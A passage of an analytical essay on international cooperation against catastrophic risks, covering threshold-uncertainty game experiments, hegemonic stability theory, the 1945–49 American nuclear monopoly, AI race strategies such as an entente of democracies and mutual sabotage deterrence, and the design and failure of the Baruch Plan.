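In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory with a poker-chip game whose payoffs show why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Each of ten players can buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought pays every player €0.05. If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15. Only 100 cheap chips are available, so the group also needs 50 expensive ones to reach 150, an average of 15 chips per player.

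Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each and the tenth considers buying none. She would save €6 and give up €0.75 in benefits from the chips, a net gain of €5.25. But the group would then miss the threshold and she would lose €15, so she buys her share. If the damage is instead uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, she still buys her share because even the smallest possible loss is bigger than €5.25.

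In the next case, the damage is again fixed at €15, but the threshold can lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Beyond 100, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, she gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, so she doesn't buy it. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in all, so the group would do best to buy all 200. The players again face a prisoner's dilemma, because no single player's purchases now decide the outcome.

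The experiment used 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups of ten in each of four treatments. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge, times ten | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
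|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Damage | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Damage and threshold | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage did not measurably reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. Only four of the twenty groups facing an uncertain threshold reduced the chance of catastrophe, at best to 80 per cent. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with about one in five when it was uncertain. The least cooperative groups also made the most ambitious proposals, and their questionnaire answers suggest they were using proposals to get other people to contribute. A negotiator who judges commitment by the ambition of a declared goal could therefore mistake the least committed parties for the most committed.

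Two groups that knew the threshold (first row) still failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When a group plans to buy exactly enough chips to reach the threshold, one defector can make it fail.

Fear of an uncertain catastrophe does increase cooperation somewhat. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups facing a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold bought 77 chips on average, compared with 49 for groups facing no catastrophe. The extra chips earned everyone a little money but gave a typical group no protection, because the threshold could not be below 100.

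### How narrow the range must be

Let R be the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, X the loss from crossing it, c the price of an expensive chip and b the benefit that each chip brings its buyer. Once the group's total is inside the range, a chip lowers the risk by 1/R, which is worth X/R to the buyer. Its net cost is c − b. If everyone else is buying enough to be safe, a player will do the same when

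R ≤ X/(c − b).

With the payoffs above, this is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold | Risk reduction from one expensive chip, in euros to its buyer (net cost €0.95) | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
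|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Can decide the outcome | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10; the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None, though one group cut the risk to 93% | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The figures in the first and last rows match those of 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is the thirty groups in the rows between. That is a small sample, but the difference in cooperation on either side of the predicted point is very large.

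The formula also gives some reason for hope about graver dangers. If X were €150 instead of €15, players could tolerate a range of about 158 chips, so uncertainty between 100 and 200 would no longer matter. The average loss therefore matters a great deal, even though uncertainty around a given average makes little difference. Barrett discusses an extreme case, based on work by Martin Weitzman, in which the expected loss has no upper limit. Every country would then want to put its economy on a war footing whether or not the others did. Barrett considers this assumption too strong. In security, c may also be enormous, and the outcome depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of restraint.

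### Warnings that come halfway through

Scientists hope to detect signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, which would narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger came closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning could help a group that began uncertain about the threshold to reach it. They gave 240 people at the University of Western Australia a version of Milinski's game, in groups of six with $40 each. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money for certain. Players made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth. In two of the four treatments, they unexpectedly learned before the sixth round that the range had narrowed.

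| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The wide warning made no clear difference. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups per treatment, the improvement in safety from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance. The 42 per cent also overstates how well groups cooperated, because when the range starts at zero, even a group that contributes little has some chance of being safe.

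After the narrow warning, a group could have eliminated the risk by giving $132, or $22 per person. Only two groups in ten did so. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, though giving exactly $120 still left a one in two chance of catastrophe.

A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a 2026 follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested this online with 750 people in groups of five, giving each person 40 tokens. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned at half-time that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. In response, they gave considerably more. All 25 groups that received the more precise warning gave at least 100 tokens, the original best estimate, compared with 80 per cent of groups that had the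 original range and no warning. But only 36 per cent of the groups with the more precise warning reached 150, compared with 28 per cent of those with the less precise warning and 28 per cent of those that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

Part of the difficulty was time, because a group that had given 50 tokens by half-time could reach 150 only if every player then gave the maximum in every round. Cost mattered too. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64 per cent reached it. An equal share of 150 was 30 tokens, which left each player with 10, compared with 4 if the group gave nothing. When the threshold was known to be 100, an equal share left each player with 20, and every group succeeded.

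### From students to governments

The game tested students playing for small sums of money, not governments. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski replies that real negotiations are much more complex but that the game captures the basic interaction correctly. That seems right about the incentives, because a government, like a student, has less reason to make a sacrifice that probably won't decide the outcome. But the game's success rates can't be used to forecast whether a treaty would succeed.

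The amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive likewise depends, by Barrett's formula, on the loss and on the cost of restraint, so no percentage applies everywhere. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may have to locate a threshold to within somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent of its value. But in the poker-chip game, every group failed even though the range of 140 to 160 was within 7 per cent of the middle value.

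Barrett and Dannenberg cite the 2009 Copenhagen Accord as real-world evidence. Countries endorsed a two-degree limit on warming but pledged too little to meet it, and their students behaved in much the same way. The resemblance is only suggestive, because ordinary free riding would have led to the same result even without a threshold.

The games also leave out rivalry for power. A student who holds back money cannot use it to dominate the others, but a state that breaks a weapons agreement may gain a lasting lead. In the poker-chip game with a known threshold, a player who buys nothing while the others do their share ends up €9.75 worse off. If defecting also won her a prize worth more than that, she would defect and accept the catastrophe. A known threshold is therefore most useful where the catastrophe would also destroy the prize, and much less useful where a government expects to survive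 the disaster and come out ahead.

Technological thresholds may also be harder to measure than climatic ones. Using evidence from ancient climates, Rockström and colleagues placed a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That range is wide, but it uses a scale that everyone accepts and can measure. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no comparable record of past crossings, and experts may not even agree on what to measure. The students all knew the limits of the range and watched the same computerized wheel pick a number from it. Governments have no comparable way to settle where a threshold lies, so each can favour the estimate that lets it carry on.

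### What a negotiator can do

When nobody knows where the danger begins, states can agree on a limit that everyone can see, such as a number of warheads, a concentration of gas or an amount of computing power used to train an AI system. They should set it at the cautious end of the plausible range, because groups in the experiments tended to settle for the middle of that range. Interim targets may also help. In a 2011 experiment by Milinski and two colleagues, adding one halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of meeting the final target.

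The weakness of such a proxy is that a state can cross it without disaster, so the parties have to punish violations themselves. In the poker-chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, if the players agree to buy 20 chips each, a player who skips her ten expensive chips saves €10 and gives up €2 in benefits and safety, so only a penalty above €8 would deter her. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as a successful example of such enforcement.

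Shared measurement is most valuable where it could bring the uncertainty below the dividing line. Small improvements may achieve little. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports that groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that had been given a range for it. Negotiators should also add a safety margin to the scientists' estimate. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 bought 151 chips on average, so they could have missed the real threshold if the measurement had been even slightly too low.

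States should also publish in advance what will count as a warning, who will declare it and what each state will then do. The direct evidence for this is thin, because the warnings in both of Hurlstone's experiments came as a surprise. Hurlstone and colleagues say that knowing a warning might come could make it more effective, or could encourage wishful thinking. The evidence is better for making new pledges part of the response. In the follow-up, pledges made at the start of the game did not predict what groups finally gave, but those made at half-time did. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend that countries renew their climate pledges after a warning. States also need the means to respond. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* describes early warning as "inert" without interventions designed and tested beforehand. It notes that the Arctic, which is warming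 more than four times as fast as the world overall, has no standing mandate or funding for early action.

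## Consider the hegemonic route: one dominant state imposes the rule

States of similar size may free-ride, haggle or doubt each other's promises. A dominant state can sometimes avoid all three problems. If it gains enough from a rule, it will uphold that rule without help, and it can pay or threaten the states that object.

Suppose a ban on some weapon is worth 100 a year to the world and costs 30 a year to police. A dominant state that receives 40 of the benefit will police the ban alone. If a smaller state would gain 8 a year by building the weapon, the dominant state can buy it off and still come out slightly ahead, but buying off two such states would bring its total costs above 40. Threats cost less than payments if they work, but if they fail, the dominant state must either back down or carry them out, which may cost far more than 30.

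### Hegemonic stability theory

This reasoning comes from the study of the world economy. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of 1929 became so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilize the system and the United States would not. A stabilizer had to keep a market open for unwanted goods, lend when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a panic. The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on power. In his account, a dominant state sets rules that suit itself, but the cost of upholding them rises as rivals catch up, and the order tends to end in a major war.

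*The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) summarizes the general claim that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from two periods of open trade, under Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory had two versions. In the benevolent version, the hegemon supplies a public good and smaller states benefit while contributing little. In the coercive version, the hegemon forces them to contribute. Both versions treat the rule as a public good, which benefits everyone. A ban that exempts the state enforcing it doesn't fit that description well, because it also gives that state a private advantage over all the others.

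Snidal's main reply was that a small group can take the hegemon's place. Suppose the dominant state's benefit falls from 40 to 20, so it will no longer pay the full cost of 30 alone. If two other states also gain 20 each, any two of the three can split the cost at 15 each and come out 5 ahead. Neither can profit by leaving, because the other would stop paying and the ban would lapse. But the third state gets its 20 without paying, and each state would prefer to be in that position, so they may haggle for a long time over who pays. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that great powers acting as a "group hegemon" need an institution to hold them to their agreement.

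Keohane himself replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the state that founded them. They give members information about one another and a record of who has kept promises, and they are easier to maintain than to create. But his cases concerned trade, money and oil, where a cheated state can usually retaliate later, so they are weaker evidence about weapons that might decide a contest at once.

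### Having dominance and racing for it

These theories concern states that are already dominant. A government that is not yet dominant may propose to win dominance first and impose safety afterwards. This is much more dangerous, because racing for dominance can cause the war or accident that dominance was meant to prevent. The race puts all the state's rivals in the position of the declining state described earlier, which attacked while it still could. It also gives the racing state reason to cut corners on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

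An already dominant superpower might supply the governance capacity Bostrom has in mind, but it doesn't follow that a state can safely become dominant.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949. Its leaders hoped this would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When Secretary of State James Byrnes met the other foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement. Over the next three years, Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan (the American proposal for international control of atomic energy) and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.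 An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have deterred more aggressive Soviet action. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes of the Berlin airlift, and western European governments had more reason to resist Soviet pressure with an American bomb behind them. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done without it. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished between deterring an adversary from acting and compelling it to act, which is usually harder. Imposing foreign control on the Soviet atomic industry would have meant compelling the Soviet Union to do a great deal while a state that already had the bomb watched.

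The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. He expected a war between two nuclear powers to destroy civilization and thought that only an international authority with a monopoly of force could prevent one. In talks and articles between 1945 and 1948, he proposed that the United States and its allies invite the Soviet Union to join such an authority and threaten war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way. In a private letter of 1948, he accepted that a war might leave western Europe in ruins but still thought it worth fighting. Russell later denied having favoured preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview, he acknowledged having supported the threat and said that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to have their bluff called. Scholars still disagree about how far he was recommending war itself.

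The United States did not act on such ideas, partly because it had too few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had also demobilized most of its wartime forces, so it could neither defend its allies on the ground nor occupy the Soviet Union.

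American officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Finally, many Americans abhorred the idea of starting a war. In NSC 68, a strategic review of April 1950, officials rejected preventive war as militarily doubtful and morally repugnant.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that spies in the Manhattan Project helped, but that without them the Soviet effort would have taken only another year or two. Better secrecy would therefore have extended the American nuclear monopoly only slightly. American dominance also did not discourage the Soviet Union from catching up, since Stalin put its bomb project on an emergency footing within weeks of Hiroshima.

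The Soviet test ended the United States' chance to keep the bomb out of a rival's hands, though it remained far ahead, with about 300 warheads in 1950 to the Soviet Union's 5 or so. To restore its monopoly, Washington would now have had to disarm a nuclear state, and it responded by seeking a new lead. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one the next year.

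### An entente of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version of the hegemonic route for AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips and equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As support grew, even its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War.

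For the hegemonic route to work, a lead in AI must translate into military superiority and last long enough to matter. Adversaries must neither steal the technology nor attack while they still can. The coalition must also be able to control its AI, and its members must trust whoever holds it. The atomic precedent is discouraging on trust. Britain had been a partner in the Manhattan Project, but under the McMahon Act of 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic information with it, and Britain built its own bomb.

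The stronger state may also be unable to dictate terms. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. He doubts that even an early superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, could disable a whole nuclear arsenal. A rival can keep its command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave the attacker's cities exposed to retaliation. Like the United States in 1948, an AI-equipped coalition might be able to win a war but consider the likely losses too great.

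### Would rivals sabotage a bid for monopoly?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would threaten to sabotage the coalition's project before it could succeed. If one state controlled a superintelligence, it could dominate the others, and if it lost control, they might all be destroyed. The sabotage would start with covert operations and cyberattacks and escalate, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect it to arise and recommend that governments stabilize it with clearer warnings and inspection.

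Delaney separates the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed the American effort by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These figures are one analyst's judgements. They imply about a 25 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

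Critics have asked how a state would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. AI research has no such obvious event. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a state could approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model may also become more capable after training, in ways its developers did not foresee.

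Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully autonomous AI research by AI systems is a usable red line. They think superintelligence would take months or years to follow, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence requires precision. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

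That reply is good on wording but weaker on detection. Everyone can see a blackout, but a rival's research may be hidden, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) emphasizes. Inspection would help, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept it. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspection to know when to carry out the threat. The state might learn this through ordinary espionage instead, if its espionage is good enough.

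Even a state that detects a dangerous project may not be able to stop it. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and computing hardware may be spread over many sites. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges and probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest AI data centres are hard to hide or bury, that most laboratories have weak security, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.

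Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project, because it loses the project either way. Suppose success is worth 100, sabotage works nine times in ten, and giving up is worth nothing. Racing then has an expected value of 10, so it remains worthwhile unless the attempt costs more than 10.

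Hendrycks and Khoja say it would. The racing state would have to protect its facilities and face escalating attacks, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project, if it steers a state towards slower and safer methods. This makes sense, but much of the deterrent effect then comes from fear of a wider conflict, which MIRI considers less stable than being able to stop the project.

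Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that sabotage would be self-defence against a bid for total power. They are right that rivals could attack even if nobody had named the strategy, but preparing for sabotage could still increase the danger. Someone who wants MAIM to succeed has reason to leave AI projects open to spying and cyberattack, as Delaney notes, while someone who wants to win the race has reason to harden them. A government unsure which policy its rival has chosen may read ordinary security as preparation for a breakout.

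MAIM can be a serious problem for the hegemonic route even if it is an unreliable deterrent, because an attack that fails to stop a project can still start a war.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions. These are that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, are rational and care most about survival.

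If so, rivals have strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. It could keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, buildings and staff involved. Or China could believe it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. If rivals can steal the research, the United States loses its lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

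A state that avoided war would still have to control its AI system. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to beat every other military and AI system, and that is when researchers would have the least time to work out how to control it. If they succeeded, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones. This could make a coup much easier, even if the state had entered the race to protect democracy.

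Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap these last two payoffs, since as printed a state would do better to hold back even against a racer.) With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one in nine chance of doing the same. They infer that inspection could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

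That inference depends on assigning a value of 0 to holding back while a rival races, which could be disastrous if superintelligence really gives its owner complete dominance. If the value is −50 instead, the required confidence rises from 11 to about 86 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's other example also shows the pressure to race. A government believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China develops it. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it races. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China develops superintelligence below 10 per cent.

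Their case against racing is therefore stronger than their case that restraint would be easy to arrange. As they say, the case against racing applies to a race for superintelligence, not to every attempt to stay ahead in technology. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, the lead may never become decisive. Other states would then have less reason to attack the leader, but the leader would also have less power to impose a rule.

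The danger grows if states are already close to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that once fighting began there, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

Some analysts would rather make coming second survivable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled forces a rival develops. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Like missile submarines in the Cold War, such measures would reduce the fear of coming second, but nobody knows how to defend against capabilities that do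 not yet exist.

### When the route works, and signs that it is failing

A dominant state is most likely to succeed if it has a large lead that both it and its rivals can see, asks for something its rivals can accept, and restrains itself afterwards. The United States met these conditions only in part during its nuclear monopoly.

| Condition | The United States, 1945–49 | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
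| A large lead | A monopoly of the bomb, but few bombs and too few troops in Europe | Each threat or payment costs more and achieves less |
| A visible lead | Everyone knew who had the bomb, but Washington misjudged how long the monopoly would last | Estimates of a rival's progress keep proving wrong |
| A goal others can live with | Stalin would not accept inspection by a rival that was already armed | Rivals hide or speed up their programmes; allies start their own |
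| Self-restraint | Washington rejected preventive war but stopped sharing atomic information with Britain | The dominant state exempts itself, or uses its position to make unrelated demands |

A state with a large enough lead to impose a rule on a great power could also threaten that rival's survival, so it has to promise not to use all of its power. This is a commitment problem, and it gets worse as the lead grows, because other states lose the means to punish a broken promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard, but he doubts that it would agree to such a tight constraint. Its rivals would also need a way to check the design and to be sure that nobody could change it later.

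Whether a government complies also depends on what the dominant state demands. A government might accept a narrow ban that also bound the dominant state, since it could comply and remain in power. It has much less reason to accept a demand that would leave it permanently at a rival's mercy, and may prefer to take its chances in a war.

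## Consider the multilateral route: membership, voting and the veto

A government that would never take orders from a rival may accept a rule that it helped write and that also binds the rival. To get such a rule, the founders of a shared institution have to settle which states must belong, who makes its decisions, and whether those decisions bind states that voted against them.

Choices about membership, voting and the veto constrain one another. A state that could be outvoted on something vital will stay out, so a body that needs every state to join usually gives the reluctant ones a veto. It will then make very few decisions that those states dislike.

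### Breadth against depth

If an agreement needs every party's consent and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980.

Suppose five states of equal size are negotiating a common cut in some dangerous activity. The largest cuts they would accept are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 5 units, respectively.

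| Members | Common cut | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 25 |
| The four most willing | 20 | 80 |
| The three most willing | 30 | 90 |
| The two most willing | 40 | 80 |
| The most willing alone | 50 | 50 |

Leaving out the most reluctant state more than triples the total, and a club of three produces the highest total. This assumes that no state's willingness depends on who else joins, which is false in an assurance game. The total is also the right measure only for an aggregate-effort problem. For a weakest-link problem, such as an engineered pathogen, a weaker rule for all five states might be safer. In an arms race, a club without the rival everyone fears is nearly useless.

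Underdal later narrowed the law to "pivotal" states, those without which an agreement cannot work. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) point out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force without the United States. However, a climate treaty can come into force without doing much to limit climate change.

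Agreements are often more ambitious where members can decide by majority vote than where all must agree. In the late 1980s, European Community talks on cleaner exhausts for small cars stalled while every government had to agree, then produced an ambitious standard once a majority could decide. But majority voting is less common in practice than formal rules suggest. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of those that members actually follow.

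Unanimity favours whatever is already in place, which is not always what the least ambitious state wants. A two-thirds rule can work the same way. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, both imposing and lifting a complete ban on trading a species require a two-thirds vote, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. Once a measure is adopted, the advantage passes from sceptics to enthusiasts. Sceptics can foresee this, so they have a reason to resist harder at the start or to demand an expiry date.

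The order of voting can matter. Suppose state A wants a strict rule and state B a weak one, and both prefer either rule to none. If the strict rule comes up first, B vetoes it, knowing that A will then settle for the weak one. If the weak rule comes up first, A vetoes it, knowing that B will then settle for the strict one.

### What a designer can trade

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat membership as one of five features states can adjust. The others are the range of issues covered, how far members centralize tasks such as monitoring, who controls decisions, and how easily the terms can change. The paper's propositions link each feature to the problem states face.

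The propositions about membership conflict. States should keep the group small when cheating is tempting, because enforcement gets harder as numbers grow, but enlarge it when they disagree over who gets what, because more members make more trades possible. A treaty on a decisive weapon faces both problems. Koremenos and her colleagues suggest restricting membership to deal with cheating and adding issues to the negotiation to deal with distribution. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty added an issue by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. But each added issue gives states something else to haggle over, and failure on one can undo agreement on the rest.

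Their propositions about control are discouraging for new technologies. They expect each state to have less control as membership grows, and they expect the largest contributors to demand the most control. They also expect states to want vetoes when they are unsure about the future. Uncertainty about a new technology therefore makes governments reluctant to let a shared body overrule them, even though it also makes that body useful.

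Flexible terms can partly replace a veto. The Antarctic Treaty required unanimity for changes during its first thirty years. After that, any member could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Trade treaties have escape clauses that let a government suspend its obligations during a crisis. In a weapons treaty, though, an escape clause might encourage governments to abandon the agreed limits.

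Koremenos and colleagues call their propositions conjectures and do not derive them formally. They also assume that states value future cooperation enough to sustain it, and they set aside the crises Bostrom worries about most, in which immediate incentives overwhelm everything else.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at the multilateral route began in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, when the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan, and the committee consulted a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

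Their report, finished in March, held that inspection alone would not work and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States could still operate power plants under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. Cheating would be easier to spot because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any other such plant would be evidence of a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there.

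The consultants also planned for the scheme's possible collapse. They wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single country would be left with all of them. The United States would hand over its facilities and bombs in stages. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

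President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the US plan for international control of atomic energy. Baruch changed the plan considerably (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). He left much of the mining and refining to private industry, and wanted a survey of uranium and thorium deposits as a first step. He also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them, in his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such a penalty. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

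The Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources early, while the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only near the end, once the system of control was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw partway through having given up little.

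On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check the Soviet Union. Historians think Moscow made the offer for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept.

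Baruch's stand on the veto had doubters from the beginning. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded his speech privately called the clause "unrealistic". But in October he told a New York audience that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*. In December the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This majority could not bring the plan into force, because the plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The plan also required Soviet consent to put Soviet mines under international ownership.

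### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan.

Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any plan. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. If this explanation is right, no voting rule would have helped. A designer should then test a rival's interest with a small, low-stakes exchange before offering anything valuable, and have a fallback ready.

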